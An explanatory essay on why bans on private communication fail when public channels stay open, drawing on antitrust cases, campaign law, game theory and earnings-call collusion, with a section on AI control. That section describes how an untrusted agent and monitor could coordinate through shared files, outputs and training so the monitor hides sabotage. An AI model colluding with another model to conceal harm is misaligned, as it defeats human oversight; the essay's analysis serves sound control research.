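# Why bans on private communication fail when public channels stay open, and what this means for AI control

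## What does a ban on private communication forbid, and what does it leave open?

A channel ban forbids communication by one route, usually a private one, and leaves other routes open. Competition law, election law and securities law contain rules that work roughly this way, and AI developers now build a similar separation between AI models. The route left open is usually a public channel, meaning any route that outsiders can also observe, such as a press release, a website, a posted price or a file that several parties can read. People subject to a channel ban have often used the public channel to do what the ban was meant to prevent.

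### Two shopkeepers

Suppose two bakers on the same street each sell a loaf for $3. Both would earn more if both charged $4, but a baker who raises the price alone loses customers to the other. The town council wants bread to stay cheap, so it forbids the bakers to telephone each other. It still lets them post prices in their windows, because customers like to know what a loaf costs before they walk in.

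One of two bakers puts a sign in his window saying that a loaf will cost $4 from Monday. The other reads it from his own doorway and raises his price from $3 to $4 by Monday. They never phone each other. If the second baker had stayed at $3, the first could have taken the sign down on Sunday night without losing a sale.

The bakers have coordinated, meaning that each chose an action that fits the other's because each expected the other to do its part. Tacit collusion is coordination against the interest of customers or an overseer, reached without an explicit agreement.

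The council could write three kinds of rule against it. A channel rule restricts the route a message takes, as the telephone ban does. Bakers who call each other break that rule even if they talk only about the weather, and bakers who never call comply with it whatever they charge for bread. A content rule restricts what a message may contain. For instance, the council could allow signs with today's price and forbid signs with next week's. An outcome rule restricts the result, whatever messages the bakers send, perhaps by capping the price of a loaf at $3.50.

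Some of these rules are harder to enforce than others. The council can enforce the telephone ban with phone records alone. To enforce the rule on signs, it has to read them and decide what counts as a future price, and sooner or later a baker will post something ambiguous, such as a notice that flour is getting expensive. A price cap doesn't require reading signs, but the council has to know what bread ought to cost, and if flour doubles in price, the cap will hurt honest bakers too.

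All three have real counterparts. The US antitrust agencies describe one for the forbidden telephone call in their submission to the OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (E.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012). American Airlines and Braniff were fighting a price war on routes from Dallas-Fort Worth. American's president contacted Braniff's and proposed that Braniff raise its fares by 20 percent, promising that American would raise its own by the same amount the next day. Braniff's president did not agree. The Justice Department sued over the offer alone, and an appeals court let the case proceed, reasoning that the two airlines together would have had monopoly power if Braniff had accepted.

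Britain's competition authority set a content rule for cement suppliers in January 2016. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2016), its order prohibited them from sending customers generic letters announcing price rises. They could still write to customers, but each letter had to state that customer's last unit price, the new one and the details of any other charges. The buyer still learns what he needs to know from such a letter, and a rival supplier would presumably learn much less. Content rules can also cover private and public communication at once. The US submission to the OECD describes a settlement that barred Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, from communicating in public or in private that it was willing to stop competing with its rivals.

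Outcome rules are harder to find in this area of law. The Ohio Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that parallel price changes alone do not prove a violation, and that a case needs further evidence that tends to show an agreement. This applies even when neighbouring petrol stations raise and lower their prices within hours of each other, which many drivers take as a sign of collusion.

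Programmers have more freedom here than legislators. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high together. The researchers then penalized any program whose price rose above the market average. Collusion dropped sharply as the penalty grew, and came close to zero when the penalty was large. The researchers didn't have to find a message or prove an agreement to apply the penalty. However, they had built the market themselves, unlike a town council regulating the sale of bread.

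### Three bodies of law

Antitrust (competition) law forbids competitors to agree on prices. In practice this makes private talk about prices dangerous for them, but each firm is mostly free to announce its own plans. US campaign finance law lets a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money, support a candidate as long as it acts independently of the campaign. The committee may generally use what the campaign has published. US securities law restricts selective disclosure, in which a company gives important information to some investors or analysts before the public has it. Under Regulation FD, the company must tell everyone.

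In all of these cases, sharing information privately can get someone into trouble when putting the same information in a press release usually would not. But none is as pure a channel ban as the one on the bakers' telephone. Antitrust law, for instance, is aimed at the agreement, and a private conversation matters largely as evidence of one.

Antitrust and campaign law also both stop short of people who simply guess right about each other. The petrol stations are one example. Another comes from the majority opinion in the US Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026), which struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Defenders of the limits pointed to a gap in the remaining rules: a donor barred from giving more to a candidate could give to the party instead, expecting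 the money to reach that candidate but never directing it there. The majority replied that a mere expectation or hope does not amount to circumvention or corruption, even if the party is likely to act on it. (The decision expressly left alone the limits on coordinated spending by outside groups, so the line between candidates and super PACs still stands.)

A good deal of coordination is therefore lawful if the parties can form accurate expectations about each other from public information. Lawmakers and courts have had fairly good reasons for leaving the public channel open.

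### Why the public channel stays open

Public announcements give customers information they need. The US agencies' submission to the OECD cites companies that announce price increases in advance so that buyers can adjust their production plans or the timing of their purchases. Advance notice of a temporary factory closure helps in the same way. A private disclosure to a competitor gives customers little or none of this benefit, and the agencies add that a private conversation can make it easier for the competitor to confirm, without saying so, that it has accepted a proposal. A ban on private disclosures therefore removes much of the harm while depriving others of little, which is not true of a ban on public announcements.

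The argument has limits. According to an OECD report, price transparency generally helps consumers but can harm them in markets already prone to coordination. A street with two bakers is an example of such a market.

Candidates' public channels stay open for a constitutional reason as well as a practical one. The First Amendment protects speech, and since 1976 the US Supreme Court has treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech, because nearly every way of reaching a mass audience costs money. Candidates, parties, private individuals and outside groups may therefore spend without limit on independent speech. Congress may still cap what a donor gives to a candidate, to prevent the exchange of money for official favours. An outside group may spend any amount on an advertisement it produces on its own, but if it produces the same advertisement at the candidate's request, the spending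 counts as a contribution and falls under the cap. A rule against candidates publishing their plans, or against outsiders acting on what they read, would conflict with the same constitutional protection and leave voters knowing less about the candidates.

Public disclosure also helps with enforcement. Federal law requires parties and candidates to disclose what they receive and spend. The Court's majority relied on these disclosures, which anyone can now search online, as one of the safeguards that made the party limits unnecessary. The three dissenting justices thought the remaining safeguards were too weak to prevent evasion, but neither side suggested reducing disclosure.

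Investors are the third group. Before the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD, companies had been giving selected analysts and large investors advance warning of their earnings, and those who heard early could profit or avoid a loss at the expense of everyone else. The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) records nearly 6,000 comment letters, most of them from individual investors who wanted the rule. Some of the other commenters warned that companies unsure of what they could lawfully say would stop talking informally to the outside world. In response, the Commission agreed that "the market is best served by more, not less, disclosure" and narrowed the final rule so that it didn't cover ordinary business conversations or dealings with the press.

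So in all three fields, the people the rule protects would lose the most if the public channel closed. The council could have ordered the bakers to cover their windows, but the customers would have been the first to complain.

### An agent and its monitor

AI control is the study of how to get useful work from AI models without relying on their good behaviour. One common arrangement uses two models. An agent does a task, such as writing software, and a monitor checks the work for mistakes or sabotage, because the agent may produce far more than people have time to read.

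Either model, or both, may be untrusted. A model is untrusted if it is so capable that its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them. The term describes what the developers know, so it can apply to a model that has never done anything wrong. Developers may still use an untrusted model as the checker, because a weaker model that they trust may not understand the work well enough to notice what is wrong with it.

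An untrusted monitor might recognise that the agent has done something harmful and still report that all is well. Designers therefore keep the two models from exchanging messages, so that they cannot arrange for the monitor to hide what the agent did. The FEC's *Coordinated communications*, a guide from the US agency that administers campaign finance law, describes a similar "firewall" that a consulting firm can set up between the staff who serve a candidate and the staff who serve an outside spender, so that information does not pass between them. The designers of an AI system can go further than a regulator, who can only punish private communication, by building the system without a private channel between the models.

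Even so, two models with no line between them still have a lot in common:

- The task. The monitor needs to know what the agent was supposed to do, or it cannot tell whether the agent did it.
- The files. The agent writes in them and the monitor reads them, including comments, names and other details that the job leaves to the agent's choice.
- Each other's outputs. Reading the agent's output is the monitor's whole job. The agent often learns the monitor's verdict too, if only because rejected work comes back.
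- Much of their training. The two may have learned from largely the same text, and they may even be copies of a single model.

The task, the files, the outputs and the models' shared training play the part of the public channel. The first three fit closely because a human overseer can open and read them, just as a customer can read the sign in the baker's window. Shared training fits less well because it carries no messages while the models work, and an overseer cannot read it directly. It belongs on the list because parties with the same background tend to make the same guesses, and a good guess about the other party can partly replace a message.

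It is debatable how far the comparison with firms holds. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that favour collusion in human markets, including a small number of parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can observe each other, clear gains for all of them, and weak outside supervision. An agent and its monitor are only two parties, they may interact thousands of times, and the monitor sees everything the agent submits. The condition about clear gains is doubtful. Two bakers would both like bread to cost $4, but developers do not know in advance whether two models share any aim that people would object to, which is why the models are untrusted.

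Channel, content and outcome rules can all be applied to AI systems. The sanctions that Idowu and colleagues propose for AI agents caught colluding include disabling their communication channels or their access to shared memory, rejecting a collusive output and making the model produce another, and lowering an agent's score when its behaviour fits a collusive pattern. Cutting the private channel is probably the simplest of these to carry out, and a designer can do it before anything has gone wrong. But a designer can't cut every channel, because a monitor has to see an agent's work to check it, just as customers have to see a shop's prices. This raises the question of what a channel ban achieves when a shared channel has to stay open for the work to be done.

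## Why can a public message coordinate people as well as a private one?

Ada runs a bakery and Ben runs a café on a street that gets few shoppers on Sundays. If both open, the street draws enough shoppers for each of them to make $400. If only one opens, hardly anyone comes, and the owner who opened loses $600 on wages and stale stock. An owner who stays closed makes and loses nothing.

Ada wants to open if Ben does, but she doesn't know what he will do. If she puts the chance that he opens at p, opening is worth 4p − 6(1 − p) to her on average, which is 10p − 6. So she opens only if she is at least 60 percent sure that Ben will, and he needs to be just as sure that she will.

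This is a coordination game, in which Ada and Ben each open if they expect the other to open and stay closed if they expect the other to stay closed. Both opening and both staying closed are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither of them could do better by changing only their own choice. A message helps if it makes each of them more than 60 percent confident that the other will open. This is difficult because Ben's confidence that Ada will open depends on how confident he thinks she is that he will.

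### Knowing that the other one knows

In *Rational Ritual*, a book about what public ceremonies do, Chwe (2001) describes two colleagues at opposite ends of a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. One of them hears the shout and sees his colleague look up, but can't tell whether she saw him. He knows that she heard the invitation, but he isn't sure she knows that he did, so he stays on the bus. If their eyes had met, they would both have got off.

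Eye contact would have given them common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe compares this to the difference between Cc and Bcc in email. Both send the same text to the same people, but only Cc lets each recipient see who else received it.

Governments that fear a revolt censor public communication, which is roughly the reverse of banning private channels. Chwe notes that they target mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, because people who see these also learn that others have seen them. In 1977 an attempt to raise the price of bread in Egypt set off major riots. Egyptian governments have since made the loaves gradually smaller and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed,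 and people are unlikely to start a riot without knowing that.

### Messages that go astray

Private messages can fail to coordinate people even when nearly all of them arrive. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) shows this with two players, only one of whom learns what situation they are in. In a version set on Ada and Ben's street, opening on a Sunday can pay only when there is a market in the next square, and anyone who opens without one loses 6. Only Ada hears from the town hall whether a market is on. If one is, her phone automatically texts Ben, his phone confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a text is lost, which happens to one text in ten. The chance of no market is 51 percent, the figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses for the case in which no message goes out.

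If Ben gets no text, he can be about 91 percent sure that there is no market, so he stays closed. Now suppose there is a market, but Ada's phone receives no confirmation. Either her text or the confirmation was lost. Her text is slightly more likely to be the lost one (53 percent), because Ben's phone could send a confirmation only if her text arrived. If her text was lost, Ben stays closed. Ada can therefore be at most 47 percent sure that he will open. That is too low, so she stays closed.

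Ben also stays closed if he gets Ada's text but no answer to his confirmation. He thinks there is a 53 percent chance that she never received the confirmation, and in that case she is closed. The same reasoning applies to every later text. Neither of them opens even after twenty texts, when both know that there is a market and each knows that the other knows.

A better phone network wouldn't help. If only one text in a thousand got lost, whoever was waiting for an answer would still be slightly more than half sure that their own last text was the missing one. Coordination fails because of the chain of confirmations combined with the size of the loss from opening alone. If Ada's phone sent a single text and Ben's never replied, she could be 90 percent sure that he had it, and both could open. They could also both open if the loss from opening alone were only 2, because each would then need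 to be only a third sure that the other would open. So private messages can work, but repeatedly asking for confirmation can keep people from acting.

Now suppose the town rings a bell on market Sundays, and each of them has a 95 percent chance of hearing it. If both plan to open when they hear the bell, then once Ada hears it, she can be 95 percent sure that Ben will open. Opening is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5 to her, and the same to him, so neither needs a reply. The bell doesn't create strict common knowledge, since either of them might have missed it. But it does meet a looser standard that Chwe mentions, in which each person believes with 90 percent probability that the other believes with 90 percent probability, and so on, and that is more than enough for Ada and Ben to coordinate.

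Making a message private doesn't make it better at coordinating people. A phone call works well because both people are on the line and hear each other's answers. A public announcement can do much the same for everyone within earshot, but it has to reach them at the same time. According to *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, coordination can still break down among several players who meet publicly but never all at once.

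Experiments support much of this. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* reports one in which participants could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner, which could earn them more but only if the partner made the same choice. More participants chose to work together when a loudspeaker had broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners or each had learned them separately.

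An announcement from one side may not be enough, though. *Communication in coordination games* compares experiments in which one player could send a message with others in which both could. Where one choice was less risky, as staying closed is for Ada and Ben, messages from both players always led to the better outcome, but messages from only one didn't always. In another kind of game, two-way messages didn't reliably help. Still, a baker who posts next week's price probably has good reason to check whether his rival posts a reply.

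### Picking one outcome among several

Ada and Ben only have to decide whether to open. People who want to coordinate often also have to choose among several workable outcomes, for example when deciding which price to charge or which of them will serve a town.

People can sometimes coordinate without any message. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and their partner named the same. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Nothing about a coin favours heads, but someone who said heads could expect a match about 86 percent of the time. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It stands out, and each person expects the other to expect him to choose it. Schelling also asked where and when people would try to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place or time. A majority chose the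 information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

People can coordinate more easily on an option that is unique. When people chose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven chose the house and would have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

A public signal can create a focal point. Schelling's example is a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. He has no authority, but even the drivers he keeps waiting longest follow his directions, because everyone can see him and the jam would be worse than waiting. Schelling also considers a crowd whose leaders the authorities have identified and removed. Without leaders, people in the crowd don't know when to act together. An "incident" that everyone notices can replace both the leaders and the communication, because each person can expect the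 others to act when it happens.

Focal points also help people coordinate when their interests partly conflict. Schelling tried games in which the prominent option paid one player more than the other, and the disadvantaged player quite often chose it anyway, knowing that the other expected him to. People who can talk privately still need focal points. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that even people who negotiate explicitly need something to bring their expectations together.

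When people do use words, the words may be cheap talk, which is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Suppose a town can support one bookshop and two chains are considering it. One announces in a press release that it will open in May. Nothing holds it to that, but if the other chain believes the announcement and stays away, opening in May is the first chain's best choice. That gives the rival a reason to believe it. However, both chains want the town, and both can issue press releases. Farrell (1987) analysed this kind of market entry in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* and found that cheap talk achieves some coordination but can't achieve complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly.

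Talk about facts has a similar limit. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) derives it for a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. Suppose a baker learns how far he and his rival could raise the price of a loaf before customers switch to the supermarket. The amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents. His rival wants to raise her price by exactly that amount, but he wants her to go 10 cents further so that some of her customers come to him. If she believed any figure he named, he would exaggerate, so she can't take his figures at face value.

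He can, however, credibly tell her whether the amount is below or above 30 cents. She then raises her price by the middle of that range, which is either 15 cents or 65. If the amount is 30, he wants her to go up by 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. He therefore prefers 15 when the amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

In the standard version of the model, he can convey at most two ranges. If he wanted her to go only 2 cents too far, he could convey five, and if he wanted 25 cents or more, he could convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions that economists have sometimes made: that talk generally leads to good outcomes, and that nobody should ever believe it.

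A public signal can coordinate people even if it has nothing to do with their decision. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a game often told as the story of a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If they go to her choice, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If they go to his, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different places, both get nothing. They can toss a coin that both see, go to her place on heads and his on tails, and average 1.5 each. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other obeys it. Without a shared signal, in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each chooses at random and averages only two thirds. A plan that ties people's choices to signals is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying his own signal while the rest obey theirs. Two firms could coordinate in the same way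 using the weather or yesterday's newspaper.

In some games private signals do better. Aumann's example is "chicken", in which each player can yield or press ahead (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other yields | Other presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Press | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players are to get the same average payoff, a signal they both see can give each at most 4⅔. A mediator who advises each player separately can give them 5. He picks one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, each with equal probability, and tells each player only his own part. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other will press, so he follows the advice, because yielding gives him 4 on average and pressing gives him 3.5.

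Coordination here depends partly on players not knowing each other's instructions, which an ordinary announcement would reveal. However, *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) shows that players can get the effect of any mediator who instructs them privately if each privately submits an input to a mechanism that then makes a single public announcement. A vote with secret ballots and a published result has roughly this form. People also seem willing to follow a mediator's recommendations. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reports that the vast majority of subjects in recent experiments did so, although it is hard to say why.

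### What makes people stick to it

Signals of this kind can't make anyone keep to a plan he would rather break. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so no coin toss can make cooperation worthwhile. Price-fixing is similar, because a baker whose rival charges $4 for a loaf can charge $3.90 and take most of the customers. Forges and Ray describe a textbook market, with straight-line demand and constant costs, in which firms choose how much to produce and outside signals don't change what they do.

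Firms that compete repeatedly have more to lose by undercutting each other than firms that compete once. Suppose two firms split a profit of 10 each period, earning 5 each, as long as both keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts the other takes all 10 until the other firm notices. From then on, both sell at cost and earn nothing. The threat to sell at cost is credible because a firm can't do better than that when its rival is selling at cost. The firms value a dollar next period at δ dollars today. The discount factor δ is lower if the firms are impatient or if the market may soon disappear.

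Keeping to the price is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ). If the rival sees the cheating at once and responds in the next period, cheating is worth 10. Cooperation therefore holds if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If the rival sees the cheating one period later, the cheat collects 10 twice, and the condition becomes

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 10δ, which means δ² ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.71.

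In general, if a firm can profit from cheating for T periods, cooperation requires δ^T to be at least 1/2. For four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84. If nobody ever sees the cheating, no δ below 1 is enough. But the required δ rises slowly as T grows. Firms with a δ of 0.9 can keep cooperating if a cheat profits for six periods, but not seven. A regulator who delays price information by a week may therefore not disrupt cooperation between two patient firms.

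The size of the profit doesn't affect these conditions. A price that gives the firms 6 or 2 to share requires the same δ as one that gives them 10, because the honest share and the cheat's takings shrink in proportion. Two patient firms could therefore sustain the highest price, a slightly raised one or anything in between, so the conditions don't determine which price they choose. The firms can use a public message to settle on one, as companies did in cases that the economist Joseph Harrington has collected. If there are only two candidate prices, one yes-or-no signal (a single bit) is enough.

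Hiding or delaying what firms see of each other makes it harder for them to enforce a shared price, but it doesn't stop them from sending messages. If the bakers sold by private order at prices nobody else saw, either could still announce $4 in the newspaper. But neither could tell whether the other was selling at $3.50, and each would have good reason to undercut the other. A ban on telephone calls, by contrast, removes some messages but still lets each baker check on his rival. A price in a shop window both announces the plan and proves that the baker is keeping to it.

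Courts have long refused to enforce contracts in restraint of trade, which Schelling describes as one way societies discourage such deals. But he adds that this can give great power to anyone else who can enforce them. He cites a 1929 magazine article about a garment trade in which price-cutters risked a bombing paid for by the price-fixing organization. Two firms that can see each other's prices don't need an outside enforcer.

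Larger groups must also coordinate punishment, because people usually join in punishing someone only if others do too. Chwe treats this as a separate coordination problem, so a public signal can help here as well. In an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, recounted in Rationale Magazine, nonsmokers felt able to object to smoking in lecture halls once "no smoking" signs went up, and smokers gave way, even though probably nobody was ever convicted of smoking there.

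### Where private talk is better

Price-fixers still phone each other even though they risk prison, so a call presumably gives them something that a press release can't.

Clarity is one difference between private and public messages. Two people whose interests differ will be vague with each other even in private, as the baker with his 30-cent threshold was. A public speaker with something to hide has a second reason to be vague, because he wants only his partner to understand him. He can do this with a code. Chwe mentions the spirituals that enslaved Americans sang in public, in which "Canaan" meant the North and freedom. But such a code works only among people who already share it. Rivals who have never spoken privately have to build one from their common history or by trial and error, and may misread each other along the way.

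A public message also reaches people the sender would rather keep out. Schelling imagines a bank clerk who would rob the bank if he could find an outside partner, and a robber looking for a clerk. Each risks severe penalties if he reveals himself to the wrong person. Advertising would quickly find them a partner, but it would also attract the police. Similarly, a firm that hints in public at higher prices alerts its customers, who can stock up or look for another supplier. Its statement also stays on record, so an investigator can compare it years later with what the firm went on to charge.

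Public messages work less well when the scheme is complicated. Suppose the bakers want to divide their customers, change prices whenever the price of flour changes, and settle whether a bad week came from cheating or from rain. They need to ask each other questions and haggle, and every public exchange gives outsiders another chance to work out what they are doing. A baker can easily post a price of $4 in the window, but it is much harder to post a plan where the town council can read it if the plan gives one baker the restaurants and the other the schools, with a year-end payment to whichever of them sold less.

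## How do competing firms coordinate through public statements?

Most publicly traded companies hold an earnings call every few months, an open conference call in which executives discuss results with analysts. Competitors can listen too. Executives can't negotiate a complicated scheme on such a call. Firms that have tried to coordinate there have kept to simple plans, such as raising one price or cutting the number of seats for sale.

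### What the law means by an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Harrington explains in *Collusion in Plain Sight* (2022), antitrust law forbids firms from agreeing to stop competing, but doesn't require them to compete. Parallel conduct alone, like that of the neighbouring petrol stations, is therefore lawful. A ban on it would be hard to apply, because a court could hardly order a station to ignore the price posted across the road when setting its own.

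Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers tacit collusion. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that it does not. Richard Posner argued in 1969 that it does, using the example of someone who places a newspaper ad offering a $10 reward for his lost dog. Anyone who returns the dog has an enforceable claim to the money, though the two have never spoken. Posner reasoned that a seller who cuts output makes an offer in much the same way, and that rivals accept it by cutting theirs. US courts still require more than such parallel cuts to find an agreement.

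A public statement about rivals is easier for a court to forbid than a silent price rise, because the court can do so without telling anyone what to charge. But it is harder to prove an agreement from a public statement than from a secret deal, because the speaker can say he was talking to investors, and his rivals have done nothing except hear him. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) points out that courts in some countries treat a firm's silence as acceptance when a competitor makes it a private offer. That reasoning doesn't work for an earnings call, because a firm often can't help learning what its rivals say in public. Proving an agreement then requires more evidence, such as rivals making matching statements or acting in a way that would lose them money unless the others did the same.

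American courts accept that firms can collude through public statements. In 2010 a federal court listed conference speeches and earnings calls among the places where this can happen. But plaintiffs have found such collusion hard to prove, and the Justice Department has mostly left these cases to private parties. Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026), in *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications*, know of no case the department has brought over public announcements since its case about airlines' advance fare notices more than thirty years ago.

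### What executives say about their rivals

Harrington collected cases in which companies referred to their rivals in public. He sorted the statements by whether they described how the speaker's own firm would respond to rivals, how rivals should behave, or how rivals would behave.

A firm that publicly says how it will respond to its rivals is making a conditional promise or threat. If a small airline says it won't raise fares first but will match anyone who does, a larger airline learns that it can go first without losing many passengers. If the larger airline says it is raising fares but will drop them again if it loses market share, the smaller one learns what will happen if it doesn't follow. Neither announcement has to include a price, because the leader can pick one later and the follower can copy it.

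Harrington thinks courts should treat an executive's public statements about what rivals should do, including praise or blame for what they have already done, as if he had made them in private. Everyone already knows that a company would like its competitors to charge more. Hearing an executive say so helps investors predict profits only if it makes competitors more likely to raise prices. The argument works better for some statements than for others. An executive who says the industry has too many factories may be giving investors his honest view of the market, but they learn little more when he adds that his competitors should close some.

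Public calls to cut output are usually vague about how much to cut. A company that cuts its output loses sales, and it gains only if enough others cut theirs too. Harrington therefore expects firms to start with small cuts and wait to see who follows.

Forecasts are the hardest to judge. "We expect prices to rise" is useful to investors if raw materials are getting more expensive. If nothing outside the industry has changed, the forecast may come true only because competitors heard it. Harrington knows of no documented case in which a forecast by itself started collusion, but he thinks that companies have used forecasts to confirm a plan. In June 2009 the chief executive of Smithfield Foods, a pork producer, said that his company had cut supply by 13 percent and that somebody else had to do something. Tyson's chief operating officer then predicted on an earnings call that pork production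 would fall into 2010. (Harrington has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in lawsuits over pork and chicken, so he is not a neutral judge of those two industries.)

### The Valassis call

In the early 2000s, two companies, Valassis and News America, supplied the coupon booklets inserted in American newspapers. Each charged advertisers $6 for a full page per thousand booklets. Valassis raised its price in June 2001, but News America didn't follow. Valassis lost market share and withdrew the increase in February 2002. Competition then intensified, and by 2004 prices had fallen below $5. Valassis had meanwhile announced that it wanted half the market.

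On 22 July 2004, Valassis's chief executive, Alan Schultz, told analysts on an earnings call that he wanted to reverse the fall in prices. Valassis would raise its price back to $6 and stop trying to gain market share. But it would charge whatever was needed to keep its current share, and if News America kept pursuing its customers, "we will go back to our previous strategy". Schultz added that he didn't expect to have to "read the tea leaves", because News America's intentions would soon show in the market.

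News America could learn from Valassis's public statements what price to charge, which customers to leave alone and how Valassis would respond if it did otherwise. Two firms that value long-term profits and can see each other's prices need little more than that to coordinate.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, concluded that Valassis would not have made these statements unless it expected its only competitor to be listening. Companies didn't ordinarily give analysts such details. The FTC also noted that securities law forbids companies from making materially false statements to investors. News America may therefore have found the offer more believable than a private one.

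There was no evidence that News America accepted the offer, so the FTC had no agreement to challenge under Section 1. It instead used Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it pursue an invitation to collude even if nobody has accepted it. The case ended in 2006 with the settlement mentioned earlier, a consent order that bars Valassis from making such offers.

The FTC brought a similar case against U-Haul, which had 54 percent of the US market for one-way truck rentals, while its nearest rival, Budget, had 15 percent. U-Haul's chief executive, Joe Shoen, had told his regional managers to price either above or below Budget and to let Budget know. On an earnings call in February 2008, he said that U-Haul was trying to act as a price leader and would give it some time, but "if it starts to affect share I'm going to respond". He also explained that rivals might not notice this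 from his prices alone, because a truck's price depends on where the trip starts and ends. U-Haul had so many prices that nobody could easily tell whether they were rising or falling overall.

The FTC again found no sign that the rival had agreed, and U-Haul accepted a consent order in 2010. Neither company paid the FTC a penalty. A firm that issues such an invitation for the first time risks little from the FTC beyond an order not to do it again, although customers can also sue. One U-Haul customer did, claiming that the attempt had raised prices by at least 10 percent even though Budget never went along. The parties later settled.

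### A statement that changed a rival's mind

Delta's internal documents from 2008 show how much a rival's public statement was worth. Many airlines had begun to charge for a first checked bag, but Delta and AirTran, which together controlled 92 percent of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, had not. Delta's analysts thought there was a 50 percent chance that AirTran would match a fee if Delta introduced one. Given those odds, their middle estimate was that the fee would cost Delta $46 million.

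On a call on 23 October, an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive, Robert Fornaro, about a bag fee. Fornaro said that AirTran had the software ready but would rather follow than lead, because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had no fee. When the analyst asked what AirTran would do if Delta introduced one, Fornaro said that he would "strongly consider it". A Delta executive then raised the probability of a match by AirTran from 50 to 90 percent, which turned Delta's estimate of the fee's financial effect slightly positive. Delta's leadership approved the fee on 27 October. Delta announced a charge of $15 on 5 November, AirTran announced the same charge a week later, and both took effect on 5 December.

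If the estimate rose in a straight line with the probability, each additional ten percentage points was worth at least $11.5 million to Delta, which would break even just below 90 percent. Delta therefore needed to be much surer of AirTran than Ada the baker was of Ben, since she needed to be only 60 percent sure before she would open on a Sunday. Fornaro's answer made Delta sure enough.

Passengers sued both airlines under Section 1. The trial court let the case go forward in 2010 but ruled for the airlines in 2017, and an appeals court upheld that ruling the next year. The courts thought collusion plausible but could not rule out that each airline had decided independently. Harrington disagrees with the courts, though the airlines had a reasonable defence, since Delta was already studying a fee before Fornaro spoke and most of the industry was also moving towards one. Still, the airlines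 would have found it much harder to defend themselves if Fornaro had given the same answer in a phone call to Delta.

Dutch investigators found evidence of how a rival reacted to a similar message. In May 2009 an executive of KPN, a mobile phone company, told a trade journal that KPN was happy with its market share of about 50 percent and would start raising prices. He added that it would have to make other plans if its share came under heavy pressure. A T-Mobile employee passed the interview to senior managers, and it was described in an internal email as a dilemma, given T-Mobile's ambition to grow. A competitor's price increase is an opportunity for a company that wants to grow, so Harrington takes the word "dilemma" as a sign that T-Mobile saw the interview as an offer to stop competing so hard. He found no evidence that T-Mobile accepted the offer.

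### Do firms act on what they hear?

Airline executives spent years calling for "capacity discipline", which meant offering fewer seats so that fares could rise. In April 2008 a Delta executive told analysts that Delta "can't do it alone" and that the industry would be in good shape if it cut capacity by 10 percent. When Southwest announced in 2015 that it would grow by 7 to 8 percent, a United executive responded that the whole industry needed discipline. The Justice Department opened an investigation that year and closed it in January 2017. In a private lawsuit, American settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million.

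By 2009 the large network airlines had cut their domestic capacity by 14.5 percent from 2007 levels, according to American Airlines' chief financial officer. That doesn't show that their public statements had any effect. The world economy was in recession, and airlines that all face a fall in demand will cut seats and tell investors about it whether or not they are coordinating.

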